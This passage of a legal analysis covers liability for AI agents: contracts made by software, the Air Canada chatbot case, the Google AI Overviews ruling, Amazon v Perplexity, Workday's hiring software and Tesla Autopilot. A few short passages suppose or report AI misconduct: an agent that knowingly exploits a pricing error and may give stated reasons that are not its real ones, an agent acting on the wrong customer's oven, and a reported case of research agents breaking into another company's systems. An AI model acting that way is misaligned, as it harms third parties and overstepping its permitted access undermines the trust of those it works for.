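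Success in the early stages would be only limited evidence that the AI rarely makes errors. If doctors find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. That limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Neither sample is large enough to reliably reveal a severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. These limits assume that the doctors notice every error. Nolla could test that assumption by having a doctor choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

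Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI continued alone. Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 496 of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%), so the long-run mismatch rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. These are the company's own figures, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, warned that using AI this way without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients and doctors.

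Nolla's pilot has had little time to produce results. Its weekly samples will need to be large enough for doctors to detect worse performance, such as after a model update. With 50 cases a week, doctors would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one error if the error rate rose to 5%, but only about a 40% chance if it rose to 1%. Returning to full review for the first 100 patients after each update would improve their chances.

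## Contracts, promises and purchases made by agents

An employee who checks the refund agent's work each morning may find that it has promised a customer an $800 refund. The retailer's payment software would block a refund of that size if no one had approved it, but it can't stop the agent from promising one. The retailer then needs to know whether it owes the money.

### How software binds a firm

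Software cannot be a party to a contract, because the law does not treat it as a person, but it can still commit the firm that uses it. English courts considered a simple example, a ticket machine at a car park, in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971). Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. The owner does not know about each sale but has agreed in advance to deal with anyone who pays.

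In 2007 the English High Court extended this idea to software that sold insurance. Insurers had given the program their criteria, and it quoted prices and issued policies without consulting the insurers. The court held that the insurers were bound even while they were unaware of the policies. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on the insurance case in deciding whether two trading programs had made a contract.

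In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers contracts made by electronic agents. As Baker McKenzie explains, the Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, at least partly without a person's review at the time. The refund agent fits this definition when it pays $80 by itself, and so does a simple pricing program. Under the Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

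The word "solely" means that a contract can still be challenged on other grounds, such as fraud or mistake. The Act also leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable to someone. They can draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

### Authority to make a promise

A human agent can bind a firm in two main ways, through actual authority or apparent authority. Actual authority is authority the firm has given the agent, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority arises when the firm's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

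Suppose the retailer has told its agent to promise refunds of no more than $100. The agent then has actual authority to promise $80 for a cracked grinder, but not $150 for a more expensive model. But if the retailer's website invites customers to "settle your refund with our assistant" and mentions no limit, a customer could reasonably believe that the agent may agree to $150. The retailer would then probably owe the money. A customer who talks the agent into promising $5,000 for an $80 grinder would have a much weaker claim, because nobody could reasonably believe that the retailer had authorised that promise.

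These rules apply to software only by analogy. A human agent agrees to act for someone, owes that person duties, and may have to compensate an outsider if she claims authority she lacks. A program can do none of this, so a customer who cannot hold the retailer to the promise has no claim against the program instead.

The analogy also makes it harder to tell whether the agent or the firm is speaking. An employee cannot normally create apparent authority just by claiming it, because the customer's belief has to come from something the firm said or did. But if the retailer's refund agent writes "I can approve this", the claim appears on the retailer's own website.

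A court could avoid these difficulties by treating the agent as a tool, like the ticket machine. Anything the agent wrote would then count as the retailer's own statement, and a limit that customers cannot see would not matter. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, prefers the comparison with employees and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because firms could otherwise escape liability for mistakes by replacing people with software. The two approaches usually lead to the same result and differ mainly when an agent has exceeded its instructions.

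### Two programs trade at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also supplied about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. As a result, the program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. Quoine had also disabled the warning that should have reported the fault. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

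B2C2, a trading firm, had its own program on the exchange. The program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders available. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so it could keep running if there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of orders led Quoine's system to calculate that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the earlier market price.

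Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a completed trade was irreversible. A separate risk notice on its website said Quoine might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this notice was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the two customers had bought by mistake.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But neither side knew that the programs were trading, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

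The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, because both programs were deterministic and B2C2's could do only what he had programmed it to do. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that mistake.

They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. If Boonen had learned of Quoine's fault on 15 April and let the program run to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost the case. But he did not know about the fault. The trial judge had also found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had even reduced it from a much higher number to 50, and then to 10.

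The majority also found that both programs had worked as designed, and that the customers were mistaken in assuming Quoine's exchange would work properly, not about the terms. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought that any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not keep the windfall.

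Mance agreed that the customers had not made a mistake about a term in the usual sense. He would have used the court's more flexible power to set a contract aside for fairness, which also lets the court protect innocent third parties. B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although neither side argued that this should prevent a reversal.

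The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results. They thought it artificial to imagine a conversation the parties had deliberately avoided. In their view, Boonen's email showed only what he thought after the trades, and his surprise suggested he had not planned to exploit a fault.

The majority's rule makes contracts more certain and gives firms a strong reason to build price limits into their software. But it offers little protection when an honest programmer chooses a bad number, because it applies only if the programmer expected that no one would accept the number except by mistake. Mance's test deals better with a price that is 250 times too high, but it is harder to apply to one that is three times too high during a market panic.

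### When nobody wrote the price

The majority's test is hard to apply to a language-model agent because nobody wrote its responses line by line. The model provider trained the model, the agent vendor wrote general instructions, and the deployer set a goal. The trial judge in the Quoine case expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

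Suppose a supplier's agent offers 1,000 grinders at $0.40 each instead of $40, and the retailer's purchasing agent, which has instructions to buy as cheaply as possible, accepts. If the contract stands, the supplier loses $39,600. The supplier would find it hard to have the contract set aside under the majority's test, because nobody at the retailer was thinking about mistaken offers when they wrote that instruction. It would have a better chance under Mance's test, because any reasonable buyer would recognise the price as an error.

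The purchasing agent's log might say, "This price looks like a typing error, so I should order quickly." Neither opinion settles whether a court should treat this as the retailer's knowledge. Treating it that way would stop firms from profiting when their agents exploit obvious errors. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the log would be uncertain evidence of why the agent placed the order.

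The case is easier if an employee reads the log and does nothing before the agent places the order. The majority take into account what the person running a program learns before the contract is made, and accept that deliberately ignoring the obvious can amount to actual knowledge. A firm therefore cannot protect itself by telling staff not to read the log.

### The airline chatbot

A false statement can make a firm liable even if nobody proves it was a contractual promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt had looked for a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

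Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied for the refund within a week of buying the first ticket. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Schneier attributes the wording about a separate legal entity to the airline, but it is Rivers's description of the airline's argument.

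Rivers based the ruling on negligent misrepresentation. A firm is liable for this if it owes someone a duty of care and carelessly makes an untrue or misleading statement, and the person loses money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers held that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. He did not have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change Air Canada's terms.

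He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. The award left Moffatt in about the same financial position as if the airline had kept the chatbot's promise. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The case is famous but has little legal authority. According to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the tribunal is an online body that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000. Its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada's defence was also weak, because it provided no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without supplying a copy. A firm might do better if it proved its terms, displayed a clear warning beside the chatbot, or faced a customer who had no good reason to believe the answer, such as the one who obtained the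 $5,000 promise.

### Consumer law in the UK

Few customers will bring a case over a few hundred dollars, so private claims give firms only a weak reason to correct their agents. The UK's CMA can act without a customer's claim. Its March 2026 guidance states that a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, and that a breach of consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A retailer with a turnover of £50 million could therefore be fined up to £5 million, and might also have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding but indicates what the regulator expects when it enforces the law.

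The guidance also covers wrongful refusals. In its example, an agent deciding on refunds sometimes fails to apply a shop's extended returns period. The CMA expects the shop to correct the agent's prompts or workflow quickly. It also expects shops to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

The CMA calls for a "human in the loop", but its examples describe an experienced person who regularly reviews the agent's conversations. Such reviews are closer to the retailer's morning check than to approving every refund in advance.

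### Google's AI summaries

A firm may also be responsible for what its software tells the public about someone else. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled that Google was directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. Under the preliminary injunction, Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each repetition.

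German courts had usually held search engines liable for other people's statements only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the court treated Google's AI summaries differently. The summaries presented information in Google's own words and structure. They also contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, so the publishers could not sue the owners of those websites. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the publishers might have had no adequate remedy.

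Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the summaries read as complete answers and gave readers no reason to check them. Like Rivers, the judges would not make readers responsible for catching the software's mistakes.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, concludes that companies are now responsible for whatever their generative systems tell the public. This goes further than the ruling. The publishers had notified Google on 2 February, and a similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, so the court left open whether Google had a duty to check the summaries before anyone complained. The case also concerned only statements, so the court did not have to decide whether an agent can commit a firm to a contract.

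The law may still change. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Vetrugno notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider a related question in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

The firms in these cases used software to communicate with the public. Shopping agents raise a different problem, because a customer uses one company's software to deal with another company. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser's optional agent, the Assistant, can search for products and buy them through a user's Amazon account.

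Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Baker McKenzie reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as ordinary human browsing. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. At that early stage, the court did not accept that an agent automatically inherits its user's permission to enter a site. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

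On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the software's design affected the result. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers.

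The court therefore concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The Assistant could not be accessing them either, because the statute applies to "whoever" enters a computer and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent and left its August decision in place.

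The decision is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says no court had decided the issue before. The appeals court ruled only on the temporary order, so the lawsuit continues in the district court. PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) adds that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers.

The ruling may also move legal risk from Perplexity to its users. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court says that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and he asks whether Amazon could now sue those users. A shopper who uses an agent that Amazon's terms prohibit could be breaking a contract without having read it.

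### When a shopping agent buys the wrong thing

The Ninth Circuit did not decide who pays for an agent's bad purchase, and it expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for harm. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a coffee grinder for less than $100, and it orders an $800 espresso machine. The agent had no actual authority to buy the machine. But the order came from the shopper's account, with her card and address, and the shop could not have known about the $100 limit. She would therefore probably owe the shop $800, whether a court treated the agent as her representative or as her tool.

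She might get the money back by returning the machine. UK consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery for any reason, but US federal law gives online shoppers no such general right. Firms that buy supplies through an agent usually lack these consumer rights and depend on the seller's returns policy.

Her next option is the card company. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use at $50. But a payment counts as unauthorised only if another person made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If the agent is a tool and not a person, the bank can argue that the shopper made the payment herself. For debit cards, US rules treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave her card or code to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

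Card networks such as Visa add their own rules for disputes between banks and sellers. The cardholder's bank can use a chargeback to reverse a payment and recover the money from the seller, for example when goods never arrive or do not match their description. These rules cover a seller's mistakes more clearly than a buyer's.

| What went wrong | Likely treatment of the payment | Who probably bears the loss first |
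|---|---|---|
| The shop sends a different grinder from the one ordered | Goods not as described | Shop |
| A thief steals the card details and buys gift cards | Unauthorised | Bank or shop, depending on the network's rules |
| The agent buys an unsuitable grinder for $90 | Authorised | Shopper |
| The agent spends $800 despite a $100 limit | Disputed, but probably authorised | Shopper |

The shopper could then seek compensation from the company that built the agent, but the result would depend on the company's terms and on liability law.

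Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build agents that make purchases for people. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when such an agent buys something its user does not want, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa will not.

Compensating shoppers for agents' wrong purchases might not cost much. If 1% of an agent's purchases were wrong, at $60 each, full compensation would average 60 cents per purchase, or less if shoppers could return some of the goods. But if card networks extended chargebacks to these cases, shops would pay for mistakes they did not make. Charging the agent's developer instead would give it a reason to improve the agent.

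Shoppers and firms can also prevent some of these losses by giving the agent a payment card with its own limit. With a $100 limit per purchase, the bank would decline the $800 order, so no one would have to argue about whether the agent had authority to place it. The limit would not stop the agent from buying the wrong $90 grinder, so the buyer might still want to approve each order before the agent pays.

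## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Contract law mostly settles who pays when an agent makes a bad promise or purchase. An agent can also injure people, damage their property or turn them down for a job. These people often have no contract that covers their loss, so they have to show that a firm is legally responsible for what the agent did.

Suppose the kitchen retailer also sells internet-connected ovens and rents a support agent that can restart them remotely. A customer asks for help with an oven that has stopped responding. The agent searches by name, finds a different customer with the same name, and turns on her oven while she is out. Nobody at the retailer, the agent vendor or the model provider chose that oven. The oven starts a fire that does $20,000 of damage to her kitchen.

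### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that it can be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker's instructions tell the operator how it will behave, so control passes to the operator. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
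3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so its maker cannot predict what it will do. If it stores those rules as numbers in a neural network, nobody can read them either.
4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
5. Some of the harm it causes is therefore beyond the control of both maker and operator.
6. Society will not give up such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap.

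Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and a mistake does not prove that its maker did a bad job.

The third step only partly applies to most of today's language-model agents. A model's parameters usually stay fixed until the provider releases a new version, so a vendor can test the same version that customers will use. But nobody can predict from the parameters how the agent will handle a request it has never seen.

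One reply to Matthias is that firms control the decision to deploy. The retailer could not have known that its agent would pick this oven, but it chose to let software turn ovens on. It can also know roughly how often the agent fails. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2% wrong will make about 170 to 230 mistakes on most days, if the mistakes are independent.

Matthias anticipated this point and answered that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help assign responsibility. This answer is unconvincing, because a firm that expects 200 mistakes tomorrow and deploys the agent anyway has accepted those mistakes, even if it cannot name the victims. Matthias concedes that a maker may be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The retailer had a safe alternative, because an employee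 could have restarted the ovens. This objection to Matthias is weaker when an agent fails in a way that nobody had seen before, since the firm then had no failure rate to consider.

Another reply is that several parties can share responsibility. Matthias looks for a single party who had enough control, but the vendor designed a search by name and the retailer never tested it on customers with the same name, so each can answer for its own part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make it harder to work out who is responsible. In practice, the blame may fall on the nearest employee, the "moral crumple zone" described earlier. Sharing responsibility also doesn't help if nobody was careless, because there is no fault to divide.

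Finally, the law can make someone pay without blaming anyone. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer has to pay even if it hired and trained the driver well. Lawmakers can write similar rules for agents. The victim of a fire would then receive compensation, although she might still feel that nobody had been held responsible for it.

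Lawmakers therefore decide whether there is a gap in compensation. But each legal route requires the claimant to prove certain things, and a claimant who cannot prove them gets nothing.

### What a claimant has to prove

| Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Usual defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm owed her a duty of care and caused a foreseeable loss by taking less than reasonable care | Any firm that was careless |
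| Vicarious liability | An employee wrongfully caused the harm in the course of the job | The employer |
| Defective product | A product was defective, and the defect caused injury or damage | The maker |
| Discrimination | A practice put a protected group at a disadvantage, or the firm meant to discriminate | The employer, and possibly its vendor |

In a negligence case, the main dispute is usually over what counts as reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. This is almost the same comparison as in the delegation rule, except that a court counts the whole loss, not just the part the firm bears.

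Suppose the agent causes a fire that does $20,000 in damage once in every 100,000 requests, an average loss of 20 cents per request. A check that matches the oven's serial number would cost 5 cents per request and prevent three-quarters of the fires, saving 15 cents. By Hand's test, the retailer is careless if it leaves out the check, but not if it decides against having an employee approve each request at a cost of $1.

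If the retailer has the check in place and a fire happens anyway, the customer will probably lose a negligence claim. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to other people.

The requirement that harm be foreseeable is less of an obstacle than Matthias's argument suggests. Courts generally require that a firm could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events that led to it. A retailer that lets software turn on ovens can foresee a fire. Financial losses are harder to recover in negligence, because courts often refuse compensation when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada succeeded, however, under the special rules for careless statements.

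Vicarious liability would suit the fire victim better, because she would not have to show that the retailer itself had been careless. But a program is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so strictly speaking the retailer has no wrong to answer for. A court could extend the rule by asking whether an employee who did the same thing would have been careless. An employee who turned on an oven without checking whose it was would clearly have been careless.

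Agents make different mistakes from people. A retailer's agent might cause half as many fires as the staff it replaced, while making some mistakes that no employee would. If a court compares each mistake with what a sensible person would have done, the retailer will look careless almost every time. The retailer will look careful if the court compares overall records instead, and the victim will get nothing. She may still be compensated if she can identify an employee who set up the agent carelessly, because ordinary vicarious liability then applies.

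Product liability claims are usually brought against the vendor. In the United States, the claimant typically has to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that it lacked a necessary warning. For example, if an agent identifies ovens by name, a safer design would have been to use serial numbers. US courts disagree on whether software alone is a product, but they more readily treat it as one when it is part of a car.

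### California bars the autonomy defence

In California, the retailer cannot argue in its defence that the agent chose the oven by itself and so no person or company caused the fire. AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This applies to the model provider, the vendor and the deployer.

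A defendant can still use every other defence. The California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* notes that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this. Three arguments remain especially useful to the retailer:

- causation, for example that faulty wiring started the fire and not the agent;
- foreseeability, meaning that no reasonable firm could have expected this kind of harm;
- comparative fault, meaning that other people were partly to blame.

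Comparative fault affects how much each party pays. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the retailer, 30% to the vendor, and 20% to the customer, who had left a cloth in the oven. She loses 20% of her $20,000 claim and can recover $16,000. For financial losses like these, California lets her collect the whole $16,000 from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other.

AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation, so the customer still has to prove negligence or a defect. The law bars the argument that the agent acted by itself, but still allows the argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. These arguments are similar, and courts will find it difficult to separate them. A firm that gave an agent broad access and never tested it should not be able to use its own ignorance as a defence. Courts can prevent this by asking what the firm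 would have found if it had tested the agent properly.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that case concerns research agents that broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has taken a similar view of autonomy. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September that he holds human operators, not the tools, accountable for "rogue" AI. His view is not law, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a firm had broken a consumer-protection rule, and private claimants cannot rely on his remarks.

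In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan contrasts the remarks with Ferguson's dissent two years earlier, when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for a general tool that other people might misuse. The two positions are compatible if responsibility depends on who operates the software. A retailer operates its own refund agent, whereas Rytr's customers decided what to do with the text. But this leaves open how far Ferguson would hold a vendor responsible for an agent that its clients operate.

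### Workday and the vendor as an employer's agent

Job applicants who sue over screening software usually rely on discrimination law. US law recognises claims of disparate treatment, where the employer means to discriminate, and disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. An applicant who claims disparate impact must identify the practice and show that it causes a significant disparity.

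Suppose a screening agent puts forward 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women. The women's success rate is 60% of the men's, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The employer could still win by proving that the agent selects for something the job requires.

Disparate impact claims largely avoid the responsibility gap, because the claimant does not have to show that anyone knew about or controlled the outcome. But the claimant still has to sue the right defendant, and US employment law mainly covers employers, who may know nothing about how the vendor's software works.

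Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells hiring software, tests whether a vendor can be liable too. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

Workday argued that the laws did not apply to it because it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the federal statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" in the legal sense means someone who acts for another, and Lin applied the term to Workday, not to the software.

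Under Lin's test, a vendor is an agent if an employer has delegated to it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses people or software to do it. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet only applied a rule the employer chose. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly helped decide which applicants should go forward.

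Lin also described a case in which nobody would be liable without this rule. A vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing this. The employers do not intend to discriminate, and the vendor is not an employer. The vendor has all the knowledge and control that Matthias requires, so the gap comes entirely from how the law defines a defendant.

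Workday won on three points. Lin dismissed the claim that it was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She dismissed the claim that Workday helped its customers break California's anti-discrimination law, because Mobley had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated or that Workday knew of it, but she allowed him to amend that claim. At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so the order does not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

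In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* describes a June 2026 ruling that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, so the applicants do not first have to prove a case against each of its customers. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed in July to get permission for an immediate appeal on the age claims.

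Workday denies that its software considers race, age or disability. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), employers used Workday's tools to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. That figure shows how large the case could become, but not whether the rejections were fair.

The applicants' main problem now is proving their claims. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that they could not see Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by the same three lawyers, reports that attorney-client privilege protects such material. A vendor can therefore learn how its software treats different groups without having to share the results with people the software may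 have harmed.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says recruiters made the decisions, so a court would have to consider job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

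Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join such a case because employers turned them down, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants in both groups. The applicants do not have those rates either. According to Workday, the data they received contains no ages, and their expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

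Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she ends the group claims, the legal rule on vendors will remain, but few applicants could afford to bring a case under it alone. An individual would need an expert to analyse the software, and that could easily cost more than one lost job is worth.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on self-driving software arose from a crash on 25 April 2019. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

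The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had overstated what the system could do. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held both Tesla and McGee responsible.

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the $129 million in compensation | About $86 million | About $43 million |
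| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla owes far more than McGee, although the jury considered him twice as much at fault.

The verdict shows that a driver's obvious carelessness does not necessarily excuse the company that designed the system. The Miami jury divided responsibility between the driver and the company, whereas prosecutors in the Tempe case charged only the test driver. The two outcomes are hard to compare because the Tempe case was criminal and the Miami case was civil.

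In February 2026, the judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla has appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company, arguing that very large punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

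Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reported one such settlement in September, over a 2023 crash that killed a driver and seriously injured his brother. The terms are secret. Settlements compensate victims sooner, but other companies learn little from them about what the law requires.

Autopilot requires a driver to watch the road, so the case is an imperfect guide to agents that work alone. A driverless taxi has no driver to take 67% of the fault. Its operator might bear all the fault, or the claim might fail if the court found that neither the operator nor the maker was careless and that the car had no defect.

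### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes product claims easier to prove. It replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. It explicitly covers software, whether a vendor installs it on a machine or rents it out over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

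Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release, and the preamble adds that a maker who designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On this approach, makers must answer for the unpredictability that Matthias treats as a reason to excuse them.

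The directive also helps claimants who cannot see inside the software. Once the owner of the burnt kitchen has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the order proportionate. It will presume that the agent was defective if

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence;
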